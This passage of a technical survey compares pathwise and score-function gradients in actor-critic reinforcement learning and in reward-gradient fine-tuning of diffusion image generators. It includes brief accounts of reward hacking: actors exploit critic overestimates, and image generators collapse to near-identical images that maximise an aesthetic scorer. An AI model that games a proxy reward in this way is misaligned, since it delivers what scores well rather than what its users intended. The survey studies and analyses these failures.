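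Haarnoja and colleagues note that a score-function estimator could also optimize this objective. They chose the pathwise estimator because the critic is a differentiable network and the estimates have lower variance.

The entropy bonus also counteracts the loss of noise described in the previous section. There, a policy scored higher under the rippled evaluator by shrinking σ, because of the term −σ². Ignoring the squashing, entropy adds α log σ, and the sum of the two terms is highest at σ = √(α/2). With α = 0.02, a policy that starts with more noise would therefore stop shrinking σ at 0.1, which is enough noise to remove the ripple. The right α depends on the scale of the rewards. When Haarnoja and colleagues made the rewards too large relative to α, the policy became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms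 and Applications*, therefore adjusted α automatically, raising it whenever the entropy fell below a target.

Both versions of SAC train two critics and use the lower prediction to limit overestimation, as does TD3, a successor to DDPG. SAC learned to move a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, a task on which DDPG made no progress. Results from a variant of SAC with a deterministic policy varied widely between runs on the same task. Haarnoja and colleagues also used SAC with automatic temperature adjustment to train a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. A three-fingered robot hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work that used PPO.

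### Values, slopes and untried actions

In both algorithms, the critic's loss measures only how far its predicted values are from target values. The actor's update uses the slope of those predictions with respect to the action, so adding 1,000 to every prediction in a state would not change the actor's update there. The values affect the actor only indirectly, because predictions for later states enter the critic's targets.

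Errors in a critic's predicted values distort its slope more when the tried actions are close together. Suppose the slope comes from the predicted values of two torques a distance h apart, and each value is off by up to 0.1. The slope can then be off by up to 0.2/h. In the arm example, where the true slope is 4, the error is at most 0.2 for torques 1 apart, but for torques 0.05 apart it can reach 4 and cancel the true slope. The critic therefore needs data on clearly different actions in similar states, which is one reason to add exploration noise.

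*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) cites earlier work in which the gradients of learned critics often pointed in different directions from gradients estimated from actual rollouts. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' predictions with the returns in test episodes. The predictions were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, where the policies were often still good. This kind of comparison would not reveal errors in the gradient's direction, because it measures only values. Some later methods fit the critic's gradient directly.

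The actor's update also relies on the critic for actions that have no recorded outcome. Each replayed state comes with one stored action and one reward, but the update differentiates the critic at a different action, either μ(s) or a fresh sample from the policy, and moves the policy up that gradient. If the buffer contains nothing similar, the gradient is extrapolated from other states and actions. The critic's targets have the same weakness, since their next action comes from a network and may never have been taken in that state.

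New data can correct these extrapolations, because the updated policy's transitions enter the buffer and the critic trains on them. But the correction can be slow. Haarnoja and colleagues used a buffer of one million transitions, batches of 256 and, in most of their experiments, one update per time step. Once that buffer is full, the latest 1,000 transitions make up 0.1% of it, and a batch contains one of them only about every fourth update. Meanwhile, the actor keeps following the slope of a critic trained mostly on older data.

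### What PPO uses a value function for

Because PPO's value function V(s) depends only on the state, it cannot rate an action that nobody has tried. It enters the estimate of how much better than expected the action at time t turned out:

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(t+n−1) + γⁿ V(s(t+n)) − V(s(t))

The last term is the baseline, and errors in it affect only the variance. The term γⁿ V(s(t+n)) estimates the return after the n observed rewards. Errors in it bias the update, but they concern a state that the policy actually reached. If V overrates that state, PPO makes the actions leading there more likely, so the policy visits it more often and PPO trains V on the rewards that follow.

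PPO can also move toward untried actions. With a Gaussian policy, making a high torque more likely shifts the mean, which makes even higher torques more likely too. PPO bases this shift on the measured outcomes of torques the policy applied, whereas DDPG and SAC rely on the critic's slope.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the de facto standard for training robot policies in simulation before transferring them to hardware, largely because it scales easily to thousands of parallel simulations. When simulations produce new data this quickly, DDPG and SAC benefit less from reusing old data.

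### REPPO: pathwise updates on fresh data

REPPO (Voelcker et al., 2025) combines a pathwise actor update with PPO's way of collecting data. By default, it runs 1,024 simulations for 128 steps each, trains on the resulting 131,072 transitions for eight passes, and then discards them. It has no replay buffer, no slowly updated target networks, and only one critic. The critic's targets blend returns over many observed steps, so they depend less on its own predictions than DDPG's targets do. The critic outputs a histogram over 151 value ranges instead of a single number, which made its training more stable.

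REPPO trains its actor with the same kind of gradient as SAC, but limits how far the actor can move from the policy that collected the data. It measures this distance in each state by the KL divergence between the old and new action distributions. Where the divergence exceeds 0.1, the update stops following the critic and moves the policy back toward the old one. This keeps the actor close to actions for which the critic has recent data. When Voelcker and colleagues removed components of REPPO one at a time, it performed worse than PPO only without this limit.

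They tested REPPO on simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot manipulation tasks from ManiSkill. On the movement tasks, REPPO and PPO took a similar time to converge, about 600 to 800 seconds on most tasks, but REPPO's normalized returns were about 33% higher. About 80% of REPPO runs reached a high performance threshold and never fell below it again, compared with roughly 40% of PPO runs.

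Sanokowski and colleagues give exact scores from the same experiments and for their own algorithm, FERPO. The table shows interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of results, after about 50 million simulated steps. The maximum return on the Control Suite is 1,000. FastTD3 is a version of TD3 for parallel simulation, and "Brax" refers to a separate implementation of PPO.

| Algorithm | What the actor uses | Control Suite return | ManiSkill success |
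|---|---|---|---|
| REPPO | Critic's slope, fresh data | 891.0 | 95.5% |
| FastTD3 | Critic's slope, replay buffer | 890.6 | not tested |
| FERPO | Critic's values, fresh data | 897.7 | 95.7% |
| PPO (Brax) | Observed outcomes | 542.8 | not tested |
| PPO | Observed outcomes | 309.8 | 84.6% |

REPPO's lead over PPO is large on the Control Suite but less certain on ManiSkill, where PPO's score is uncertain by about 9.5 percentage points either way. REPPO also needs a large batch of fresh transitions each round. When Voelcker and colleagues reduced the batch, REPPO's average performance dropped steeply, while PPO did best with small and medium batches. They attribute REPPO's need for data to its critic, which generalizes better when it trains on more.

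The critic's slope may not explain these results. FERPO uses the same network architectures as REPPO and closely follows its critic training, but never differentiates the critic with respect to actions. For each state, it samples several actions, typically 16, from the policy that collected the data, and makes the ones the critic rates higher more likely. FERPO roughly matched REPPO on both benchmarks and did somewhat worse on four humanoid walking tasks, with a return of 33.2 against 34.6. These findings and the strong results of REPPO's own score-function variant suggest that most of the gain over PPO comes from having a critic that can rate many actions in each state. FERPO still relies on the critic's ratings of actions with no recorded outcome, but it draws those actions from the policy that produced the critic's training data.

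## What happens when the critic is wrong?

The actors in DDPG, SAC and REPPO all learn from the critic's predictions for actions the agent hasn't tried. Some of those predictions are too high and others too low. The actor moves toward actions with high predictions, so it tends to end up at actions whose predictions are too high.

### How the actor selects overestimates

Suppose ten torques would each lead to a return of −10. The critic's predictions have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 1.5 too high on average, even though the critic has no overall bias. With a hundred torques, it will be about 2.5 too high.

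*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that a similar bias arises when an actor takes small steps along a gradient instead of comparing every action. The paper compares the policies produced by two small updates of the same length, the first along the critic's gradient and the second along the true gradient. The first policy has the higher predicted return, and the second has the higher true return. If the critic does not underestimate the second policy, its prediction for the first must be at least as high as the first policy's true return.

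Bootstrapping, or using the critic's own predictions in its targets, then spreads the error. The actor favors actions with high predictions, so overestimates enter the target for the previous state, and later updates carry them further back. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the errors from all later steps add up, discounted as rewards are. If every step contributes an overestimate of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the prediction ends up 10 too high.

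"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured how much the critic overestimates returns by training DDPG for a million steps on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. It compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were clearly too high on both robots.

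Another experiment varied how quickly DDPG's slow network copies follow the current networks. With a fixed policy, the critic's values converged to similar levels at every speed, even without slow copies. When the policy kept learning from the critic, the values diverged if the copies followed quickly. In this test, divergence therefore took both bootstrapping and an actor that kept moving toward the critic's errors.

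### Three changes to DDPG

This work produced TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target for both. If one critic's prediction for an action is too high by chance, the other's will often be lower. The lower prediction can be too low, and *WD3* (2020) argues that this underestimation hurts performance. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation safer than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors.

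TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic's error time to shrink before the actor follows the critic's slope. Finally, it adds a little random noise to the next action when computing the critic's target. The critic then learns values averaged over nearby actions, which flattens narrow peaks like those in the ripple example, although the actor still follows the slope at a single action.

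The table shows average returns near the end of one million training steps, over ten runs. HalfCheetah and Ant are two more simulated robots.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the lower of two predictions | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
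| TD3 without noise on target actions | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

Taking the lower prediction mattered most on three of the four robots, and removing it cut the return on Ant by 80%. Removing it made little difference on HalfCheetah, where most of the improvement over the original DDPG came from better settings. The harm from overestimation therefore depends on the task.

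In the same comparison, PPO's best average return was 1,795 on HalfCheetah and 1,083 on Ant, while TD3's was 9,637 and 4,372. With a million steps of experience, following the gradient of an imperfect critic worked much better than PPO on these tasks, once TD3 had limited the critic's overestimation.

### How new data correct the critic

When the policy keeps collecting data, an overestimate can lead it to try actions whose results correct the critic. The one-joint arm's critic, which extended a straight line beyond its data, predicts a score of 12 for a torque of 5. If the actor chooses that torque, the arm overshoots and actually scores −4. Refitting the critic with that result added to the training data lowers its prediction for high torques.

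*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this "corrective feedback" and shows that it is less reliable when the critic bootstraps. In the arm example, the critic trains directly on the observed score. But a bootstrapped target depends on the critic's prediction for the next state, and if that prediction is wrong, visiting the current state more often does not correct the error.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree of seven states, where the policy starts at the root, chooses a branch twice and receives a reward at the end. The policy passes through the root on every attempt but reaches each endpoint less often. The root's value therefore gets the most updates, many of them based on endpoint values that are still wrong. For a family of larger problems, they proved that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with depth, even when every transition is available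 for training. In their experiments on small problems, the critic's error sometimes kept rising in the states the policy visited most.

### Training on a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without collecting more, for example when trying new actions would be expensive or dangerous. The policy can still move toward an action the critic overrates, but it never takes that action during training, so the critic is never trained on the action's true result.

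Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested DDPG in this setting on Hopper. A separate DDPG agent collected the data, and they trained the offline agent on three kinds of dataset:

- **Varied data:** everything the collecting agent experienced over a million training steps, with strong exploration noise.
- **Shared data:** the collecting agent's replay buffer, with both agents training on it at the same time.
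- **Expert data:** a million transitions from a collecting agent that had finished training.

The offline agent did much worse than the collecting agent on all three datasets. With shared data, the gap was large in every trial, even though both agents learned from the same transitions with the same algorithm. The offline critic's values diverged while the collecting agent's stayed stable. On expert data, the offline agent soon switched from the expert's actions to others that the critic overrated. Fujimoto and colleagues call the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic predictions for state-action pairs missing from the data.

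More data of the same kind may not help. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained SAC on expert data for HalfCheetah in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The policy's returns were negative, while the critic predicted enormous positive ones, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. Expert data contain few bad actions, so they provide little evidence to lower the critic's predictions for those actions.

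These failures can also occur without an action gradient. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on Atari games. One network played, and the other, passive network trained on the same data in the same order. Both chose among a small set of game controls by comparing predicted values, so there was no actor and no action gradient. The passive network still generally failed to learn to play well. When its own play supplied 10–20% of its training data, the gap in performance between the two shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

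Ostrovski and colleagues also gave the passive network the active network's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own errors. This removed the overestimation but closed only a little of the performance gap. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but the main cause is how networks extrapolate to actions rare in the data.

One remedy, used in Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's BCQ algorithm, is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A generative model proposes actions similar to those in the data, and a second network adjusts each proposal slightly by following the critic's gradient. BCQ then takes the adjusted action with the highest predicted value. On every task, it matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. With larger adjustments on expert data, performance fell and the critic's values became less stable.

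### Which way of using a fixed critic works best?

An actor that follows the critic's slope can exploit the critic's errors. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is safer not to follow the slope. They trained critics on recorded data without an actor, then used each critic to produce policies in three ways.

Weighted imitation copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high predicted values. It maximizes the average over the dataset of

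exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a | s)

The pathwise method, DDPG+BC, follows the critic's slope at the policy's average action μ(s) but also pulls the policy toward the recorded action a. It maximizes the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + λ log π(a | s)

The constant β sets the strength of the weighting, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The third method samples several actions from a policy trained by plain imitation and takes the one with the highest predicted value.

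Across 15,488 training runs, the pathwise method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. On a simulated walker with exploratory data, the pathwise method scored 191, sampling scored 140 and weighted imitation scored 99. The exception was a robot manipulation task with camera images, where the pathwise method scored 20 and weighted imitation scored 23.

Park and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, weighted imitation can only output blends of recorded actions, while the pathwise method can move somewhat beyond them when the critic's gradient points that way. Second, weighted imitation tends to rely on few examples, since an action weighted e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one weighted e². Third, all its weights are positive, so it can make even bad recorded actions more likely, and a flexible network may copy the whole dataset.

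The same paper reports that a fixed critic's gradient can help even after training. At test time, moving each of the policy's actions one step up the gradient improved results on many of the eight tasks.

These results show that the critic's slope is useful near the recorded data. They don't show that an actor can safely follow it everywhere, because the pathwise method always pulled the actor toward recorded actions as well. They also don't settle how pathwise training compares with score-function training in general, because a score-function method can sample new actions and make bad ones less likely, which weighted imitation cannot do.

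### Flow and diffusion policies

Many recent offline methods use flow or diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. These policies can represent several distinct good actions, whereas a single Gaussian would blend them into one. But according to *Q-Flow* (2026), backpropagating the critic's gradient through all of these steps makes training noisy and unstable.

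Newer methods therefore limit which part of the policy the critic's gradient trains. Flow Q-learning (FQL) trains a simpler policy that imitates the flow policy but produces an action in a single step. *Q-Flow* notes that this simplification limits which actions the policy can represent. *DeFlow* (2026) keeps the flow model as an imitation policy and uses the critic's gradient only to train small corrections to its actions, much like BCQ's adjustments. DSRL leaves the flow model fixed and trains a second policy to choose its input noise, as *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) describes.

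*Guided Flow Policy* (2025) still describes pathwise training with an imitation term as the best-performing approach in standard offline reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue against training the actor on the critic at all. They train a flow policy purely by imitation, freeze it, and use a separately trained critic to choose among its proposed actions. On 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 68.5% with one type of critic. The gain was smaller, from about 51% to 57%, over an actor explicitly trained with the pathwise method.

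Lin and colleagues also measured how far training on a critic moves a policy from the data. They marked out a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions. The share of actions outside it was 6.8% for plain imitation, 16.8% for a pathwise method with an imitation term and 31.3% for weighted imitation. The pathwise policy moved less than the weighted one, but this result probably depends on how strongly each method favors high predicted values.

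Selecting among proposals can also exploit the critic's errors. On a task with two cubes, the success rate was 5% with one proposal, 77% with four and 62% with thirty-two. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more unusual actions that the critic overrates. This is the same selection effect as in the ten-torque example, and it occurs without any gradient.

Park and colleagues found that sampling usually did worse than pathwise training. This may be partly because sampling can only select from the actions that the imitation policy proposes, and an imitation policy trained on exploratory data may rarely propose good ones.

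### Getting stuck on a local peak

An actor can also fail when the critic is right. If the critic's values have several peaks, following the gradient may lead the actor to a low peak even though the critic correctly assigns a higher value to another action. This is a failure of optimization, unlike exploiting the critic, where the actor finds an action that the critic overrates.

*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka et al., 2024) studied tasks where this is likely. Some used simulated robots modified so that only actions inside certain separate regions had any effect. In others, the policy chose a point in a continuous space, and the system recommended the nearest of 10,000 items. Neighboring items can have very different values, which creates many peaks in the Q-function.

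The SAVO method trains several actors in sequence. Once one actor has found an action, SAVO raises all lower predicted values to that action's value. This removes the lower peaks, and the next actor searches the peaks that remain. Because the flattened areas have no slope, SAVO trains the later actors on smooth learned approximations of the modified values. It then uses whichever actor's action has the highest value under the original critic.

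To separate the actor's failure from the critic's errors, Jain and colleagues trained a system with three actors until it performed near-optimally, then removed the two extra actors and kept the critic. Performance dropped significantly, so the remaining actor had not found the good actions that this critic could identify. Periodically resetting a standard TD3 agent's networks did not help. On the unmodified robot tasks, where the critic's values had simpler shapes, a single actor did as well as SAVO.

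Jain and colleagues also removed the noise that TD3 adds to target actions. That noise flattens false peaks in the critic's estimates, but in their tasks nearby actions could have truly different values, and SAVO did worse when they put the noise back.

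## How are image generators trained by backpropagating a reward?

Like the flow and diffusion policies in the previous section, most image generators turn noise into an output over many steps, typically 50. The main methods for training them on a reward model's gradient differ in how many of those steps the gradient passes through.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During pre-training, developers add Gaussian noise to real, captioned images, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the caption and the noise level. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's predictions to remove it. Stable Diffusion, the model in the early experiments below, works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

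Let xₜ be the latent with t steps to go, c the prompt and n(xₜ, c, t) the noise that the network predicts. The sampler first guesses the finished latent, then adds back a smaller amount of noise:

guess = (xₜ − σₜ n(xₜ, c, t)) / αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ × guess + σₜ₋₁ n(xₜ, c, t)

The constants α and σ set how much image and how much noise the latent contains at each step. DDIM, a widely used sampler, adds back the predicted noise and no fresh noise. The prompt, the starting noise and the weights therefore determine the image, which provides the differentiable path that the pathwise estimator requires.

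The objective is the average score of the finished image over prompts and starting noise:

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

To compute its gradient, backpropagation starts at the reward model and finds how the score changes with each pixel. It carries that slope through the decoder to the final latent x₀. At the last denoising step it calculates two things: how x₀ depends on the network's weights, which contributes to the weight update, and how x₀ depends on x₁, which carries the slope back to the step before. The same happens at every earlier step. All steps share one set of weights, so their contributions add up:

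∂r/∂θ = Σₜ ∂r/∂xₜ₋₁ × ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ

The reward model normally stays frozen throughout. Unlike DDPG's critic, it never learns from the new images that the generator produces.

### Fitting the steps into memory

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every layer at every denoising step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal et al., 2023) estimates that one step of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, so 50 chained steps would take about a terabyte. Two techniques make this manageable.

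Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the original weights fixed and add a small trainable correction to each layer. A layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a layer 1,000 units wide, W has a million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 have 16,000 in total. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 800,000 weights this way instead of 800 million, which halved the memory to about 500 gigabytes.

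Gradient checkpointing stores only a few values, such as the latent at the start of each step, and recomputes the rest when backpropagation reaches that step. This cut memory use to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU, but roughly doubled the computation per update.

### Where to cut the gradient

Cutting the gradient off partway, by treating some latent as a constant, can also save memory and time. The main methods differ in where they cut it off.

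| Method | What the reward model scores | Steps the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | A guess at the finished image from a random late step | One |
| DRaFT | The finished image | All |
| DRaFT-K | The finished image | The last K |
| DRaFT-LV | The finished image and re-noised copies of it | The last one, repeated for each copy |
| AlignProp | The finished image | A random number, up to all 50 |

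Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the first such method, ReFL, in *ImageReward*. They trained a reward model on about 137,000 human comparisons of images and used it to score the sampler's guesses along a 40-step run. Every guess scored low during the first 15 steps. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, scores the guess from there, and backpropagates the score through that step alone to update the weights. It alternates these updates with ordinary pre-training on real images to slow overfitting to the reward model.

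Xu and colleagues chose a random late step because training only on the very last one was unstable and gave bad results. However, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, in which Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT, reports that DRaFT-1, which uses only the last step, did slightly better than their version of ReFL. It isn't clear why the results differ.

DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the one-step gradient. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished latent, removes it in one step, scores the result and adds the gradient of that score to the total. Using two such copies per image, it trained about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with around 10% more computation.

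Clark and colleagues also tried to save computation by calculating the reward model's gradient once, for the finished image, and reusing it instead of scoring each copy. Training became unstable and the model didn't learn effectively. They suggest that the gradient may differ between the finished image and the copies, even though the images are nearly the same. If so, the reward model's gradient changes over very small distances, as in the earlier example of an evaluator with a ripple.

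A later method, DRTune, blocks the gradient in a different place, at the network's input, and trains on only some of the steps, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024). The sampler computes each latent partly from the network's output and partly from the previous latent directly, so the gradient can still reach early steps along the direct path without passing through the network dozens of times.

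### Why fewer steps worked better

Clark and colleagues found that the full gradient worked worst, even though it is the only one that is correct on average for the objective. They trained Stable Diffusion for 10,000 updates on HPSv2, a reward model based on human preferences, and measured the average HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Method | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
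| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

On a different reward, a score for aesthetic quality, results also got worse as K rose beyond 10.

The likely cause is that gradients explode as K grows. If each step amplifies a small change by 10%, ten steps amplify it 2.6 times and 50 steps amplify it 117 times. Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, substantially improved training through all 50 steps, but training through one step still worked better. Beyond 30 steps, the gradient was also nearly at right angles to DRaFT-1's, so the one-step gradient is a different update rather than an approximation of the full gradient.

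Training only the last step can change more than an image's fine details because every step uses the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching on the trained adapter for only some of the steps. The adapter had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much, and using it in the early steps also helped.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also advise against full backpropagation. When they tried it, the model collapsed within two passes over the training data and then drew the same image for every prompt. But they found that backpropagating through very few steps did worse than using more. The original model scored 2.74 on their HPSv2 scale. Backpropagating through one step raised the score to 2.91, ten steps raised it to 3.14, and AlignProp's random number of steps raised it to 3.30. They argue that early steps mostly settle an image's content and late steps its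 fine detail, so backpropagating through only the last few steps neglects content. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different training settings, and don't establish how many steps are best. In practice, most implementations leave the early steps out of backpropagation, according to *ImageReFL* (2025).

### Faster training, then collapse

In 2023, two methods that backpropagate a reward, DRaFT and AlignProp, trained image generators far faster than DDPO, the main score-function method. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. On identical hardware, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that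 AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

The earlier calculation about dimensions predicts this kind of gap, because a latent contains thousands of numbers. When Prabhudesai and colleagues showed people images from both methods, 82% of the responses favored AlignProp, the faster method, for quality, and 64% favored it for matching the prompt.

Training on the aesthetic score improved the images at first, but with longer training every prompt began to produce very similar high-scoring images, which Clark and colleagues call reward hacking. The objective partly explains this. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, and the average score doesn't reward variety, so a policy that always produced the single highest-scoring image would be optimal. A slower optimizer with the same objective would still move toward that policy.

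Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, describe the usual correction, a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. If α is the strength of a KL penalty, the best possible policy draws images with probability proportional to

p_pre(x) × exp(r(x)/α)

where p_pre is the pre-trained model's distribution. With a large α, the generator keeps most of its original variety. As α approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring images.

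Clark and colleagues randomly disabled units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but this did not prevent collapse, even when they disabled 95% of them. Adding a bonus for differences between images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and could make the images overly stylized. Of the remedies they tried, multiplying the finished adapter by a constant below 1 worked best. This moves the model partway back to its original weights. A model trained on HPSv2 scored higher on PickScore, a second preference model, with this scaling than with a KL penalty or early stopping.

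Their results also give a rough idea of how much of a gain on one reward model carries over to another. Training with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training on PickScore raised it by 0.018, about a fifth as much. Some of the difference may come from exploiting HPSv2's errors, but the two reward models also learned from different people's preferences and may reward different styles.

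Other rewards failed more visibly. Clark and colleagues trained one generator to fool an image classifier and another to make images that are hard to compress. With too much training, the second generator filled its images with fine texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

Score-function training needs the probability of each output, which is hard to compute for a finished image from a diffusion model. Xu and colleagues cited this as a reason why the methods used for language models would not carry over. A month later, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which avoids this problem.

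DDPO treats each denoising step as a separate action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent, and the action is the next latent. The sampler must add fresh noise at each step, so that the next latent follows a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. Its log-probability is then easy to calculate. The only reward comes at the end, and the gradient is

E[ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇θ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

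Each term in the sum needs backpropagation through only one denoising step, so the gradient cannot explode along the chain of steps as DRaFT's can. A second version uses PPO's clipped probability ratio to reuse each batch of images for several updates.

Because the reward is just a number, any method of scoring an image can supply it. Black and colleagues used the image's JPEG file size. They also had a vision-language model describe each image and rewarded images whose descriptions matched the prompt.

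Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that carries the noise toward an image. Their standard sampler is deterministic, so it gives no probabilities to differentiate. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) makes it random without changing the distribution of latents at any stage. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the change as

random next latent = deterministic next latent + σₜ × fresh noise − (σₜ² / 2t) × predicted noise

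The last term compensates for the noise that the second term adds. Flow-GRPO then generates a group of images for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every denoising step that led to an image gets that image's advantage. To save time, the sampler takes only 10 steps during training. The resulting images are worse but still good enough to learn from.

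The results made the method popular. GenEval tests whether an image shows the right objects in the right number, color and position. *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists a GenEval score of 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before training and 0.95 after Flow-GRPO. The position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

Later methods address two weaknesses of Flow-GRPO. One is that it gives every step the same advantage, regardless of how much each step contributed to the result. DenseGRPO scores the sampler's prediction of the finished image before and after each step, and credits the step with the difference in score. Like ReFL, it relies on early predictions of the finished image, but it doesn't differentiate the reward model.

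The other weakness is slow training. MixGRPO adds randomness only within a moving window of steps and uses a fast deterministic sampler elsewhere, and its quickest version cut training time by 71%. Neighbor GRPO does not convert to a random sampler at all. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT do not calculate a probability for each step. Advantage Weighted Matching weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by how good each image was, and DiffusionNFT uses a similar loss to contrast good images with bad ones. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that both are roughly 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

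### Which approach do researchers favor?

Most recent work uses only the reward's numerical value and does not backpropagate through the reward model. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers following Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. This count shows interest in the approach but does not prove that it gives better images.

Developers have probably shifted away from reward gradients mainly because the rewards they now want to use don't provide a useful gradient. GenEval checks a list of conditions, and text-rendering rewards compare the words in an image with the prompt. Speed is also a weaker reason to use reward gradients than it was in 2023, since the comparisons that heavily favored them were with DDPO, whose successors are much faster. Some researchers also worry that reward gradients make reward hacking worse.

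Reward gradients are still used where the reward is differentiable. *CRAFT* (2026) uses single-step ReFL to train a generator that places particular people or objects from reference photos into new images. Part of the reward depends on the generator's attention, meaning which parts of the reference photos it draws on for each part of the new image. *CRAFT* describes ReFL and DRaFT-1 as well suited to large models because of their memory use and stability.

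Liu, Shao and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning fails on generators that need only one or two steps. LaSRO instead learns a differentiable substitute for the reward, which takes latents as input, and trains the generator on the substitute's gradient.

### Critics for half-finished images

LaSRO's substitute reward works much like the critic in DDPG, because it provides a gradient where the original reward may have none. A critic can also score an unfinished image, so the gradient would not need to pass back through the whole chain of generation steps.

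Clark and colleagues tried training an image generator with the deterministic policy gradient. Their critic predicts the final reward from a noisy latent and the noise the network is about to remove, and its gradient trains the network at each step separately. They built the critic by adding an adapter to the reward model and applying it to the sampler's guess at the finished image. This worked better than DRaFT through all 50 steps but worse than the versions of DRaFT that backpropagate through fewer steps. The critic avoided the exploding gradient of the full 50 steps, but its own gradient was inaccurate because it predicted poorly for the early steps, when the latent is mostly noise.

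Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, attribute this inaccuracy partly to the reward model's input. Guesses from early steps are blurry and unlike the images that reward models are trained to judge. A diffusion model is trained on noisy latents, so they turned a copy of the generator into a critic that reads the latent directly, and trained it briefly before using it to train the policy. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, a policy trained with this critic scored 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for policies trained with critics that judge decoded images. The new critic also ran about three times faster because it doesn't need to decode images.

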